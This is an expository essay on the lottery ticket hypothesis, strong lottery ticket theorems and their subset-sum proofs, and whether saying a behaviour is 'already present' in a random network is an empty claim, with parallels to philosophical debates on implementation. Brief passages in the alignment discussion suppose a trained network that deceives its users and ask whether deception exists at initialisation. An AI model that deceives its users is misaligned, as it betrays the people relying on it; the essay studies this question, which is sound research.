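# When is a behaviour "already present" in a random neural network? The triviality problem and the measures proposed to solve it

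## What it means to say that an untrained network already contains a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph. Since about 2018, researchers have reported that part of what a trained network does was in some sense already present in the random weights. These pre-existence claims appear in machine learning, neuroscience and debates about AI safety, and the people who make them often mean different things by "already present". On some readings, the claim is true of nearly every behaviour anyone could name, so we learn nothing from it about the behaviour in question.

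### Weights, masks and subnetworks

A neural network is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer feeds into the next, and the last layer gives the output. We write θ for the list of all the weights and f(x; θ) for the output on an input x.

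A random network is an untrained network with weights drawn from a probability distribution, usually a bell curve. A computer generates all the weights from one short number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the code can rebuild the network exactly.

Training usually means gradient descent. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on example data. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of the data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

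Pruning deletes some of a network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, and the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ) is the network with every weight in θ whose mask entry is zero set to zero. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, which for 300 weights is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Specifying one mask takes n bits, one for each choice between keeping and deleting a weight.

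Suppose a ReLU neuron has three inputs between 0 and 1 and random weights 0.98, 1.03 and −1.40, and the target (the function said to be present) is x₁ + x₂. On the input (1, 1, 1), the neuron gives 0.61 and the target gives 2. The mask (1, 1, 0) deletes the third weight and leaves the other two unchanged, so the neuron now computes 0.98x₁ + 1.03x₂. This subnetwork approximates the target to within ε = 0.03, meaning that the two outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the stated range. Specifying this mask among the eight possible ones takes three bits.

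### Two lottery ticket hypotheses

Much of the talk of pre-existing behaviours goes back to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Engineers already knew that they could delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, and that the thinned-out networks were hard to train from the start. Frankle and Carbin found a way to get thinned-out networks that were not. They drew a random network with weights θ₀, trained it, deleted the smallest of the trained weights, and reset the remaining ones to their values in θ₀. (In most of the experiments they repeated this cycle, deleting more weights each time.) Then they trained the remaining subnetwork on its own.

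Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is that some mask m exists, keeping far fewer weights than the full network has, such that training from the masked initial weights m ⊙ θ₀ matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights of a small network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the whole network did. The starting values mattered as well as the wiring. With the same mask but fresh random weights, the subnetwork took 2.51 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

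On this hypothesis, the random network contains a good starting point for training. The ticket need not recognise any digits before training begins, and it may not even be specific to digits. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes later work by Morcos and colleagues in which a ticket found with one dataset kept its advantages when they trained it on another. Those advantages look more like general trainability than a particular behaviour.

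For larger networks, resetting the weights all the way to θ₀ stopped working, so Frankle's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, claims only that trainable subnetworks exist "from an early point in training", rather than "at the start". *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports that a more stable training method makes the full reset work again. Whether a large random network contains a winning ticket therefore depends partly on the training method.

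The strong version of the hypothesis drops training altogether. *Double-Scoring* (2026) calls a subnetwork a strong ticket if it performs the task with its random weights unchanged, and calls Frankle and Carbin's kind a weak ticket. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues applied masks to untrained networks and got 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Guessing gives 10% on either, though a linear classifier gets about 88% on MNIST. Later searches did much better. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes one that found an untrained subnetwork inside a random Wide ResNet-50, an image network, that matches a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on the large ImageNet benchmark. Under the strong lottery ticket theorem, as stated in *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025),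 pruning alone can with high probability turn a random network into an approximation of any sufficiently smaller target network.

Forum summaries have often conflated the weak and strong versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis. In the most quoted one, the AI Alignment Forum question *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, Kokotajlo (2020) writes that at random initialisation "there is a sub-network that is already decent at the task", and that training reinforces it and dampens the rest. The quoted words are roughly the strong hypothesis. The claim about training resembles Frankle and Carbin's separate, untested conjecture that SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialised weights.

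Daniel Filan, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments. Kokotajlo answered that experimenters get the ticket by resetting a trained subnetwork to its starting weights, so the ticket at the start and the ticket at the end are surely the same. Filan replied that these reset tickets don't perform well before training and are just easy to train. Strong tickets do perform well before training, but researchers find them without resetting trained weights, and nobody had shown that the two kinds were the same. Kokotajlo accepted this and added a note to the question calling the earlier understanding "importantly wrong", or at least well ahead of the evidence.

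*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) defines the trainable kind of ticket correctly but still goes on to suggest, with some hedging, that practical training "resembles identification of a pre-existing subnetwork". That doesn't follow from a ticket being easy to train.

### Three senses of "contains"

In 2021 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, quoted Kokotajlo's summary in a LessWrong post and doubted that present-day networks contain dog-recognising circuits before training. Kokotajlo asked why not, and Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, joined the discussion, which distinguished three meanings of "contains".

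The strictest standard is that one neuron in the random network, with all its connections in place, already responds to dogs and to little else. Wentworth thought the lottery picture needs this standard, because gradient descent could then learn to use that neuron's output. He found it implausible for dogs, because ten yes-or-no inputs already allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions, a photograph has many thousands of inputs, and no network has enough neurons to cover more than a vanishing share of the possibilities. He granted that dog detectors are more special than arbitrary functions, but not by enough to make up for the shortage of neurons.

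Simple edge detectors, by contrast, can plausibly arise by chance. To detect a vertical edge, a neuron looking at a patch of three by three pixels needs weights of one sign down the left side and the opposite sign down the right. About one random draw in 32 has this pattern, and an image network has dozens of filters in its first layer alone. Wentworth accepted that very small circuits like these may well exist from the start.

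Experiments on faces fall between these cases, and their results conflict. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) measured the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network, with random weights. On average, about 250 units (0.6%) responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, at a significance level of 0.001. By chance, about 43 units would pass at that level, and only half of those would favour faces. The preference also held on new face images. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used a far stricter threshold and found no units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 20 random networks of four designs. They found some with a looser threshold, but the selectivity of those units did not hold consistently on images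 outside the selection set. The disagreement is probably due largely to the different thresholds. In any case, a unit that responds somewhat more to faces on average is far from a reliable detector, so Wentworth's doubt about dogs seems to stand.

Demski asked why a detector should have to be a single neuron to count as present. Suppose no neuron tracks dogs but some weighted sum of neurons does. Gradient descent could find the weights quite easily, so it would seem odd to call the dog detector absent. This is presence in a combination. Jarrett and colleagues found evidence in 2009 that random features can be useful in this way. Random filters, followed by some standard processing, worked almost as well as learned ones on a small image dataset.

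Wentworth agreed that something looser than one neuron might be right, and had a candidate, the parameter tangent space. It consists of every function of the form

F(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x; θ₀),

that is, the random network's own output plus any weighted sum of its partial derivatives, one derivative for each weight. If training moves the weights of a very large network only slightly, then this linear formula nearly describes the result, and the functions available to gradient descent are roughly the ones in this space. Demski drew the consequence. Gradient descent does in fact produce dog recognisers, so on this view a dog detector was there all along. More or less, came the answer, except that it would be there in the derivatives and needn't be there in any neuron.

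This sense of "there" is generous. Wherever the toy neuron above has a positive output, its derivative with respect to each weight is the matching input, so the tangent space in that region includes every weighted sum of the three inputs, not just x₁ + x₂. The premise about small movements is also open to doubt, because linearised networks tend to do worse than the real ones and can't account for neurons that come to compute new features during training.

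The loosest of the three senses is presence under a mask, meaning that some subnetwork recognises dogs once the rest of the network is removed. Strong tickets are present in this sense. Demski cited the strong theorem against Wentworth's counting argument, since the number of possible circuits may be enormous but so is the number of subnetworks in a slightly larger network. Wentworth replied that this is a different claim, because cutting connections alters what the remaining neurons compute. Before the cut, those neurons take input from the rest of the network and don't activate for dogs, so SGD has no reason to strengthen them for that purpose. Demski agreed that the original claim had been ambiguous, and that "contains" can mean "contains under pruning".

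Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, tested masks on a network small enough to interpret. The network evaluates a logical formula, and in the run they illustrate it reached an accuracy of 0.978 after ordinary training. They took the mask that keeps the largest quarter of the trained first-layer weights and applied it to the starting weights instead. Accuracy rose to 0.856 before any retraining, because deleting weights had created many of the patterns that the finished network uses. Applied to the trained weights, the same mask lowered accuracy to 0.725. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket should not be described as a finished circuit already present in the initial weights. In a related experiment, a random mask and a mask derived from training left the same share of nearly correct patterns overall,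 about 37%. At the places each network ended up using, however, the share was 55% with the random mask and 69% with the other, which held information from training about where such patterns would be useful. These are toy networks, and the picture in large ones could be messier.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, care which sense applies because it changes what training has to do. If an unwanted behaviour such as deception is present from the start, in a form that gradient descent can act on, avoiding anything that would teach it is not enough, and training must select against it. *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes this worry of Demski's. If the behaviour is absent, training would have to build it, and developers have some chance of interrupting that process. In a comment on *Understanding the Lottery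 Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth said that this difference between selecting a behaviour and constructing one is what matters for the problem. He contrasted selection with biological evolution, which took a long time to build anything much like an agent.

Wentworth also offered an example that suggests presence under a mask is very easy to achieve. Imagine a network in which many parallel connections join every pair of neurons, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask that keeps only the connections of weight 1 and 4 gives a total weight of 5, and other choices give other totals, so a suitable mask can turn the network into any circuit with that number of neurons. The network therefore contains a dog detector, but it also contains a detector that calls every dog a cat, and Wentworth thought it wrong to say that there was anything useful in it. The claim that a behaviour "is in there" needs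 some further condition before it can be false.

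## Why a large random network contains every smaller network

Wentworth's imagined network could imitate any circuit because its parallel connections had the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The weights in an ordinary random network don't follow this pattern, but they work almost as well. The strong lottery ticket theorem is based on this idea. Three groups proved different forms of the theorem in 2020, and later work has extended it to other kinds of network.

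The theorem is interesting only because of the sizes involved. *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (Sreenivasan, Rajput et al., 2021) points out that a random network exponentially wider than the target will contain weights nearly identical to the target's by chance. The theorem requires a far smaller random network, because a mask can combine random weights as well as select them.

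### Copying one weight

The smallest possible target is a single connection, which multiplies its input x by a weight w. Suppose w = 0.30 and the copy must be accurate to within ε = 0.01. We can draw random numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, and keep or discard each one.

The obvious method is to draw until one number lands close enough. A draw falls between 0.29 and 0.31 one time in a hundred, so this takes 100 draws on average. In general it takes about 1/ε draws, so ten times the precision requires ten times as many draws.

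It is much cheaper to keep several numbers and add them up. Take these eight:

0.62, −0.41, 0.17, −0.88, 0.35, 0.09, −0.23, 0.74

None of them is within 0.01 of the target, and the nearest, 0.35, is off by 0.05. But eight numbers have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and exactly three of those have a sum that is close enough:

- 0.17 + 0.35 − 0.23 = 0.29
- 0.62 − 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.30
- −0.88 + 0.35 + 0.09 + 0.74 = 0.30

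For every weight between −0.5 and 0.5, not just 0.30, some subset of the same eight numbers has a sum within 0.015 of it. Covering that range equally well with single numbers would take at least 34 of them, even if they were evenly spaced.

Each further random number doubles the number of subsets, so the sums become roughly twice as dense. Halving the error therefore costs about one more number, where the obvious method would need twice as many. This suggests that a subset needs only about log(1/ε) draws. The computer scientist George Lueker proved it in 1998, long before anyone applied the result to neural networks. Lueker's theorem concerns n numbers X₁, …, Xₙ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For some constant C, if n ≥ C log(1/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε every target z between −1 and 1 has a subset S of the numbers with

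|z − Σ_{i∈S} Xᵢ| ≤ ε.

The random draw comes first and the targets come afterwards, so one set of numbers serves all of them.

Counting subsets doesn't prove this, because the sums might bunch together and leave gaps. *Revisiting the Random Subset Sum Problem* (da Cunha, D'Amore and colleagues, 2022) gives an elementary proof that shows how the gaps fill. We say a target is covered if some subset of the numbers drawn so far has a sum within ε of it. Before the first draw, the only subset is the empty one, with sum zero, so the covered region is a small interval around zero. After we draw a number X, a target z is covered if it was covered before, or if z − X was, because we can add X to the subset whose sum was within ε of z − X. Each draw leaves the covered region in place and adds a copy of it, shifted by X.

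Some of the copy lands on ground that was already covered, and some falls outside the range. Even so, if v is the covered share of the range from −1 to 1, the average share after the next draw is at least

v × (1 + (1 − v)/4).

While v is below one half, it grows by at least an eighth per draw on average. Beyond one half, the same formula makes the uncovered share shrink by at least an eighth per draw on average. Both changes are exponential, so a number of draws proportional to log(1/ε) takes the covered share from ε to one half, and a similar number brings the uncovered share down to ε/2. The gaps that remain have a total length of at most ε, so every uncovered target is within ε of a covered one and within 2ε of some subset sum. (The rest of the proof bounds the chance that a run of draws falls far behind the average.)

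### From one weight to a whole network

A network normally has only one connection between two neurons, so there are no weights to add up. The proofs therefore add a layer of n neurons between the input x and the output. Neuron i receives x through a random weight aᵢ and passes its result on through another random weight bᵢ. Without a nonlinear function in the neurons, path i would multiply x by aᵢbᵢ, and a mask that kept some of the paths would multiply x by the sum of their products. Choosing the mask would then be exactly the subset-sum problem. The products cluster near zero, but Lueker's theorem also holds for any distribution that gives every part of some interval around zero a reasonable chance.

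The ReLU gets in the way, since it turns negative signals into zero and each path therefore transmits only one sign of x. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use the identity

wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx),

where σ is the ReLU. For w = 0.3 and x = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0, and for x = −0.5 it is 0 − 0.15. So the mask needs to choose two subsets of paths. Paths with positive aᵢ respond only to positive inputs, and the mask keeps a subset of them whose products add up to roughly w. Paths with negative aᵢ respond only to negative inputs, and the mask does the same with those. The price is about twice as many neurons.

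*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a whole network. A target neuron with d inputs has d weights to copy. The mask gives each input its own group of neurons in the extra layer by deleting the connections from all other inputs to that group. If each group copies its weight to within ε/d, the errors add up to at most ε. This accuracy takes about log(d/ε) neurons per group, so the whole target neuron needs about d log(d/ε).

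A layer of d such neurons has d² weights but needs no new groups, because the target neurons can share the d groups they already have. The incoming weights aᵢ are the same for every target neuron, but the random outgoing weights are different for each one, so each has its own set of products from which a subset can be chosen. The resulting d² copies are not independent, but the chance that at least one fails is still no more than the sum of their separate chances. Making each failure d² times less likely keeps that sum small and only adds a term to the logarithm.

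Repeating this construction for each layer copies a network of l layers. Each target layer takes two random layers, so the random network has depth 2l. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones and could grow along the way. To prevent this, Pensia and colleagues assume that each of the target's weight matrices has spectral norm at most 1, which means that multiplying by it never makes a vector longer. The ReLU doesn't amplify the error either, because it never increases the difference between two signals. If each layer's copy is accurate to ε/2l, the total error is at most (1 + ε/2l)ˡ − 1, which is less than ε.

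Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, analyse the case without the assumption about length. In their example, the target has ten layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01. With the assumption, their formula requires each copied weight to be accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Without it, errors can multiply from layer to layer, so each weight must be accurate to about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. Even so, the number of random neurons per target weight rises only from 630 to 2,450.

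### The theorem and the first three proofs

In Pensia and colleagues' version, the theorem fixes a depth l, a width d, an error ε and a failure probability δ. The random network g has 2l layers of weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Its extra layers have about C·d·log(d²l/min(ε, δ)) neurons each, for some constant C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network f of depth l and width d that meets the condition on length has a mask m such that

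‖f(x) − g(x; m ⊙ θ)‖ < ε for every input x of length at most 1.

As with the eight numbers, a single draw of θ works for all the targets, so the computer can generate θ without anyone knowing what f is.

Malach and colleagues had proved the first version a few months earlier, but their proof needed a much larger random network. It copies each weight with one suitable pair of paths instead of the sum of a subset, so the size of the random network grows with a power of 1/ε. Pensia and colleagues give the required width as about d⁵l²/ε². For the example with ten layers of 100 neurons, Orseau and colleagues calculate that this approach needs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ random neurons per target weight, compared with 630 for their own.

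Orseau and colleagues reduced the number by drawing the weights from an unusual distribution, in which small values are much more common than large ones. If the possible values are divided into bands, each two thirds the size of the one above, a draw is equally likely to land in any band. They build the target weight by adding up draws, at most one from each band. Starting with the band of largest values, they add a draw from the band whenever the amount still needed exceeds the top of that band. After k bands the amount still needed is at most (2/3)ᵏ, so twelve bands are enough for an error of 0.01. By their formula, 88 draws give a 99% chance that no band is empty.

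They suspected that ordinary uniform weights would work nearly as well but couldn't prove it. Pensia and colleagues, working independently at the same time, proved it using Lueker's theorem. Their proof also covers weights drawn from a bell curve, and the shared groups reduce the width from about d² log(dl/ε) to about d log(dl/ε). Counting the available masks shows that, for shallow networks, this width is close to the smallest possible.

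Pensia and colleagues also tried the subset-sum step on a trained network with 397,000 weights that classified 97.19% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. They replaced every weight with a sum of random numbers, using 3,725,871 numbers in all, and the accuracy stayed at 97.19%. They report about 21 numbers per weight, but the totals imply about nine. Each weight had its own random numbers, drawn from a range that suited this network, so the experiment didn't test the shared groups. It does suggest that few draws are needed in practice.

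It matters that the mask can delete single connections. Malach and colleagues also considered masks that can only delete whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer. Such masks are about as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights, which resembles the presence in a combination that Demski described. Networks trained that way need either exponentially many random neurons or exponentially large output weights to approximate even a single ReLU neuron.

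### Binary weights, attention and finite precision

The random weights needn't vary in size. Sreenivasan and colleagues proved a version in which every weight is +1 or −1, apart from a common scaling factor in the last layer. They write each target weight to a limited number of digits, rescale it to a whole number, and build that number out of ones. Splitting a signal into two paths of weight 1 and adding them back together doubles it, so a few layers can produce 2, 4, 8 and so on, much as in Wentworth's example. This makes the random network deeper as well as wider, by logarithmic factors.

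The copy needs the scaling factor to match the target's numerical output, because a network whose weights are all 1 or −1 can compute x or 2x but not 0.5x. For a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a factor of 10⁻⁷⁰. For classification, only the order of the outputs matters, so the factor can be left out.

Attention was harder to cover. This part of a transformer, the design behind modern language models, calculates how strongly each position in a text should draw on the others. It multiplies the inputs by a query matrix and a key matrix, then compares the results. A mask on one random matrix can only keep an entry or set it to zero, so it can't turn that matrix into an arbitrary one. But the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and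 colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the target's product as a single matrix, and the two random matrices as the two layers that copy it. It treats the other two matrices, called value and output, the same way.

The random attention mechanism therefore needs larger internal dimensions but no extra layers. For inputs of dimension d and H attention heads (copies of the mechanism that run in parallel), internal dimensions of about d log(Hd^{3/2}/ε) are enough. The proof extends to whole transformers as long as they have no normalisation layers, which rescale signals between steps. Most language models have such layers, so the theorem does not yet apply to them.

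So far the weights have been real numbers with unlimited precision (except for the binary ones), while a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, assume that the weights of both networks lie on a grid between −1 and 1 with spacing h, and that each copied weight may be off by k grid steps. The width then grows with

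log((1/h + 1)/(k + 1)).

If h shrinks towards zero while the permitted error kh stays fixed at ε, this becomes log(1/ε), as in Pensia and colleagues' theorem. If k = 0, the copy is exact and this becomes log(1/h + 1), which is roughly the number of bits in each weight. *Quantization vs Pruning* had already proved the exact case, but with a chance of failure that falls much more slowly as the random network grows. So on a computer, a large enough random network can contain an exact copy of the smaller network.

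The sizes compare as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| Work | Random weights | Width of the random network | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malach and colleagues | uniform | d⁵l²/ε² | 2l |
| Orseau and colleagues | mostly small values | d² log(dl/ε) | 2l |
| Pensia and colleagues | uniform or bell curve | d log(dl/min(ε, δ)) | 2l |
| Sreenivasan and colleagues | +1 or −1, last layer scaled | d log²(dl/εδ) | l log(dl/ε) |
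| Otsuka and colleagues | uniform, attention only | d log(Hd^{3/2}/ε) | same as target |
| Kumar and colleagues | on a grid | d log((1/h + 1)/(k + 1)) | 2l |

Kumar and colleagues describe a construction by Rebekka Burkholz that needs only l + 1 layers instead of double the depth, but the network must be somewhat wider. Others have proved versions of the result for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

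### What "every" covers, and how large a target fits

The theorem covers every network of a fixed smaller size with bounded weights, approximated to within ε on bounded inputs. People sometimes overstate these results by saying that a random network contains every function.

The inputs must be limited because doubling the input of a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, and so doubles any error in the copy. No approximate copy could stay within ε on inputs of every size. The limits on the weights are milder, as Orseau and colleagues' example showed, and a larger random network can make up for looser limits. The scale of the random weights also matters little. Engineers usually start wide networks with weights much smaller than 1, but Malach and colleagues note that rescaling the output corrects for this.

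The fixed size limits what the theorem covers. Wentworth's counting argument implies that a small network can compute only a tiny share of all possible functions, and the theorem does not cover the rest. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough, and Malach and colleagues conclude that pruned random networks can too. But in that result the function is chosen first, and the size of the random network depends on it. A complicated function may need an enormous target network and a still larger random one. No single random network contains approximations to all functions, because it has only finitely many masks.

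We can also turn the theorem around and ask what a given random network is sure to contain. With 2l layers of D neurons, it contains every target (within the limits above) that has l layers and a width d satisfying

C·d·log(d²l/min(ε, δ)) ≤ D.

Suppose the random network has 20 layers of 10,000 neurons, and ε and δ are both 0.01. The size of the target network it is guaranteed to contain then depends heavily on the constant C, which most of the papers leave unspecified. Kumar and colleagues' version of the elementary subset-sum proof gives C as 60/log(17/16), or about 990. With that value, the random network is not guaranteed to contain even a target two neurons wide.

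The true value of C is surely much smaller. Kumar and colleagues drew random whole numbers between −M and M and looked for subsets that added up to exactly 42. They nearly always found one when they had more than about 1.5 log M numbers. If we double 1.5 to allow for the two signs of the input, C is about 3, and the same random network should contain every ten-layer target up to about 190 neurons wide. Such a target has around 360,000 weights. The copy needs about 38 million of the random network's two billion weights, or roughly 100 for each target weight. This estimate is rough and probably optimistic, because products of random weights are less evenly spread than the numbers in the experiment.

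Searches have found strong tickets in much smaller networks. The untrained subnetwork that matched ResNet-34 on ImageNet came from a network only a few times larger. But that subnetwork only had to be about as accurate as ResNet-34 on one set of photographs, whereas the theorem requires nearly the same output on every permitted input.

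## The argument that bare presence is an empty claim

Suppose a random network is large enough to contain a subnetwork that reads handwritten digits. Reordering the subnetwork's ten output neurons gives another network of the same size that mislabels digits, for example by labelling every 3 as an 8. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and only one gives all the right labels. The strong lottery ticket theorem covers every target up to a certain size, so the random network contains all of these versions. It is therefore just as true that the network could misread digits in 3,628,799 ways before training as that it could read them correctly.

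### Three premises

The triviality argument generalises this example:

1. Every target in a large class is, to within ε, a subnetwork of this random network.
2. The same holds for nearly every other random network of that size.
3. A claim informs us about a behaviour or a network only if it could have failed for some rival behaviour or some rival network.

If all three are true, knowing that a behaviour is present as a subnetwork does not help us identify the behaviour or the network.

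We can measure how much we learn from being told that a network contains a given target. In information theory, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives us log₂(1/p) bits of information. If a random network contains the target with probability 99%, then learning that it does gives us about 0.015 bits. We can learn much more about a small network. The three-input neuron in the first section contained x₁ + x₂ to within 0.03. If we draw three weights from a standard bell curve, only about one neuron in 6,300 contains that target so accurately, so learning that one does gives us about 12.6 bits. The claim that a target is present under a mask is therefore informative for a tiny network, but it becomes empty as the network grows and presence becomes nearly certain.

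### What the size limit leaves standing

The claim that a behaviour is present in a random network has some content because even a very large network is finite. The example network in the previous section has two billion weights, so it has 2 to the power of two billion masks. The number of functions that take 31 yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer is 2 to the power of 2³¹, and 2³¹ is about 2.15 billion. Each subnetwork can closely approximate at most one of these functions, so the network must lack nearly all of them. A behaviour that is present in the network is therefore not one of the great majority that only a larger network could compute.

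This is real information about the behaviour, but not about the random draw. We would learn as much from any sufficiently small network that showed the behaviour, whether it was trained or built by hand.

The size limit matters more for claims about a large trained model and its own starting weights. On the optimistic estimate in the previous section, the network with two billion weights is guaranteed to contain only targets with less than 1/5,000 as many weights. A trained model has as many weights as its starting network, so the theorem does not guarantee that the starting network contains a copy of it. The claim that everything a large model can do was present from the start could well be false. The triviality argument applies only to behaviours that a much smaller network could also show.

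The premise about other random networks also depends on how we draw the weights. If every weight in a ReLU network is positive, raising an input can never lower the output, and masking weights doesn't change this. None of the network's subnetworks can compute x₁ − x₂, so the presence of that function would distinguish an ordinary random network from an all-positive one. But engineers don't start training with all-positive weights, and the premise seems to hold for the networks they do use, as long as the target is small enough.

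### Claims that are true of everything

The principle about rivals looks too strong as it stands, because a claim that holds for every random network can still be a needed premise. Zhou and colleagues, and others after them, searched for masks that make untrained networks perform a task. If good subnetworks didn't exist, no search could find them. The theorem therefore supports the claim that pruning alone can be enough to learn. It even helps that the theorem holds for nearly every draw, because an engineer can then start searching from any seed.

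In this case, however, we learn about pruning, not about digits or one particular network. Similarly, knowing that fire needs oxygen is useful for designing a furnace, but the oxygen in a house doesn't explain why that house burned and its neighbours didn't. Suppose that a trained network deceives its users, and that both a deceptive and an honest network are small enough for the theorem to cover. The trained network's starting weights then contained both, so the presence of the deceptive one can't explain why training produced a deceptive network rather than an honest one.

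We can keep the principle if we restrict it. A universal truth may support conclusions about random networks in general, but it gives no reason to single out one behaviour from its rivals, or one network from others of its kind. Most pre-existence claims are meant to single out a particular behaviour or network.

### Masks and marble

In Wentworth's imagined network, each pair of neurons is joined by parallel connections whose weights double from one to the next. With eight connections per pair, weighted from 1 to 128, the mask entries read from the largest weight to the smallest give the total weight in binary, so 00000101 gives a weight of 5. A circuit of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so its mask has 39,600 entries, which are the circuit's weights written one after another. The network before masking is the same for every circuit, so all the information that makes the result a dog detector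 is in the mask.

Another participant in the discussion with Wentworth and Demski cited a sculptor's remark that the statue is already inside the stone, and the sculptor just removes the extra pieces. The participant agreed that this is technically true but thought it missed the point. The information that distinguishes the statue from any other piece of stone comes entirely from the choice of what to remove. The stone only has to be larger than the statue, which is much like the size condition in the theorem.

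Someone replied that if training works by discarding bad candidates, the starting material must matter a lot. Most functions that fit the training data would do badly on new data, so the candidates must be weighted towards functions that generalise well. This seems to be one way random networks could differ from marble, and from Wentworth's network, which has exactly one mask for each total weight. Among the eight random numbers in the previous section, three subsets have a sum within 0.01 of 0.30, but only one has a sum within 0.01 of 1.97. Both targets are present, but a claim of bare presence leaves out the fact that the first is present three times as often.

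### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a finite number of states according to fixed rules. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

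Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes and reconstructs the proof. Radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect a rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. For the period from 12:00 to 12:07, let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If we count the rock as being in A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then it goes through ABABABA over the seven minutes, just as the automaton should. Any other automaton without inputs only requires a different grouping.

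Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, used a wall instead. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so under that description the wall is running WordStar. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs. The lottery ticket theorem has the same condition on size. Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. He cared more about his claim that whether something counts as a 0 or a 1 always depends on an observer.

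Chalmers tightened the definition so that an object doesn't implement an automaton just by passing through the right sequence of states once. If it were in a state labelled A, for whatever reason, it would have to go on to a state labelled B. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because it might have done something else if the weather had been slightly different. Real automata also have rules for states that don't come up on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Putnam's grouping captures only one trace of the automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one run.

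Chalmers admits that the rock argument can be repaired by supposing that the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of clock states to label, so there are enough states to cover every rule of the automaton, and all the "would" statements are true. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers took this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

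Automata with inputs are harder to fake, but still too easy. Suppose a device outputs zero for every input, and we add a dial and a record of its past inputs. Under the same kind of labelling, it implements an automaton that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers found this hard to accept, so the final definition divides the automaton's state into components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object and change as the rules require. A fake implementation then works only if every region stores the whole previous state. With three components, the fake triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

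Even this definition counts some absurdly large fake implementations as real. Chalmers mentions the option of accepting them, since a system that size might contain every computation, as Borges's imaginary library contains every possible book. He would rather exclude them with a further condition on their causal structure, which he leaves unspecified. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responded with a weaker thesis than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program.

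The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took another approach in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He considered a waterfall whose physics turns each of n initial states into a different final state. For any shuffle of the numbers 1 to n, we can label the initial states 1 to n in order, and label each final state with the number that the shuffle assigns to its initial state. Under these labels, the waterfall "computes" the shuffle, which could represent good moves in chess.

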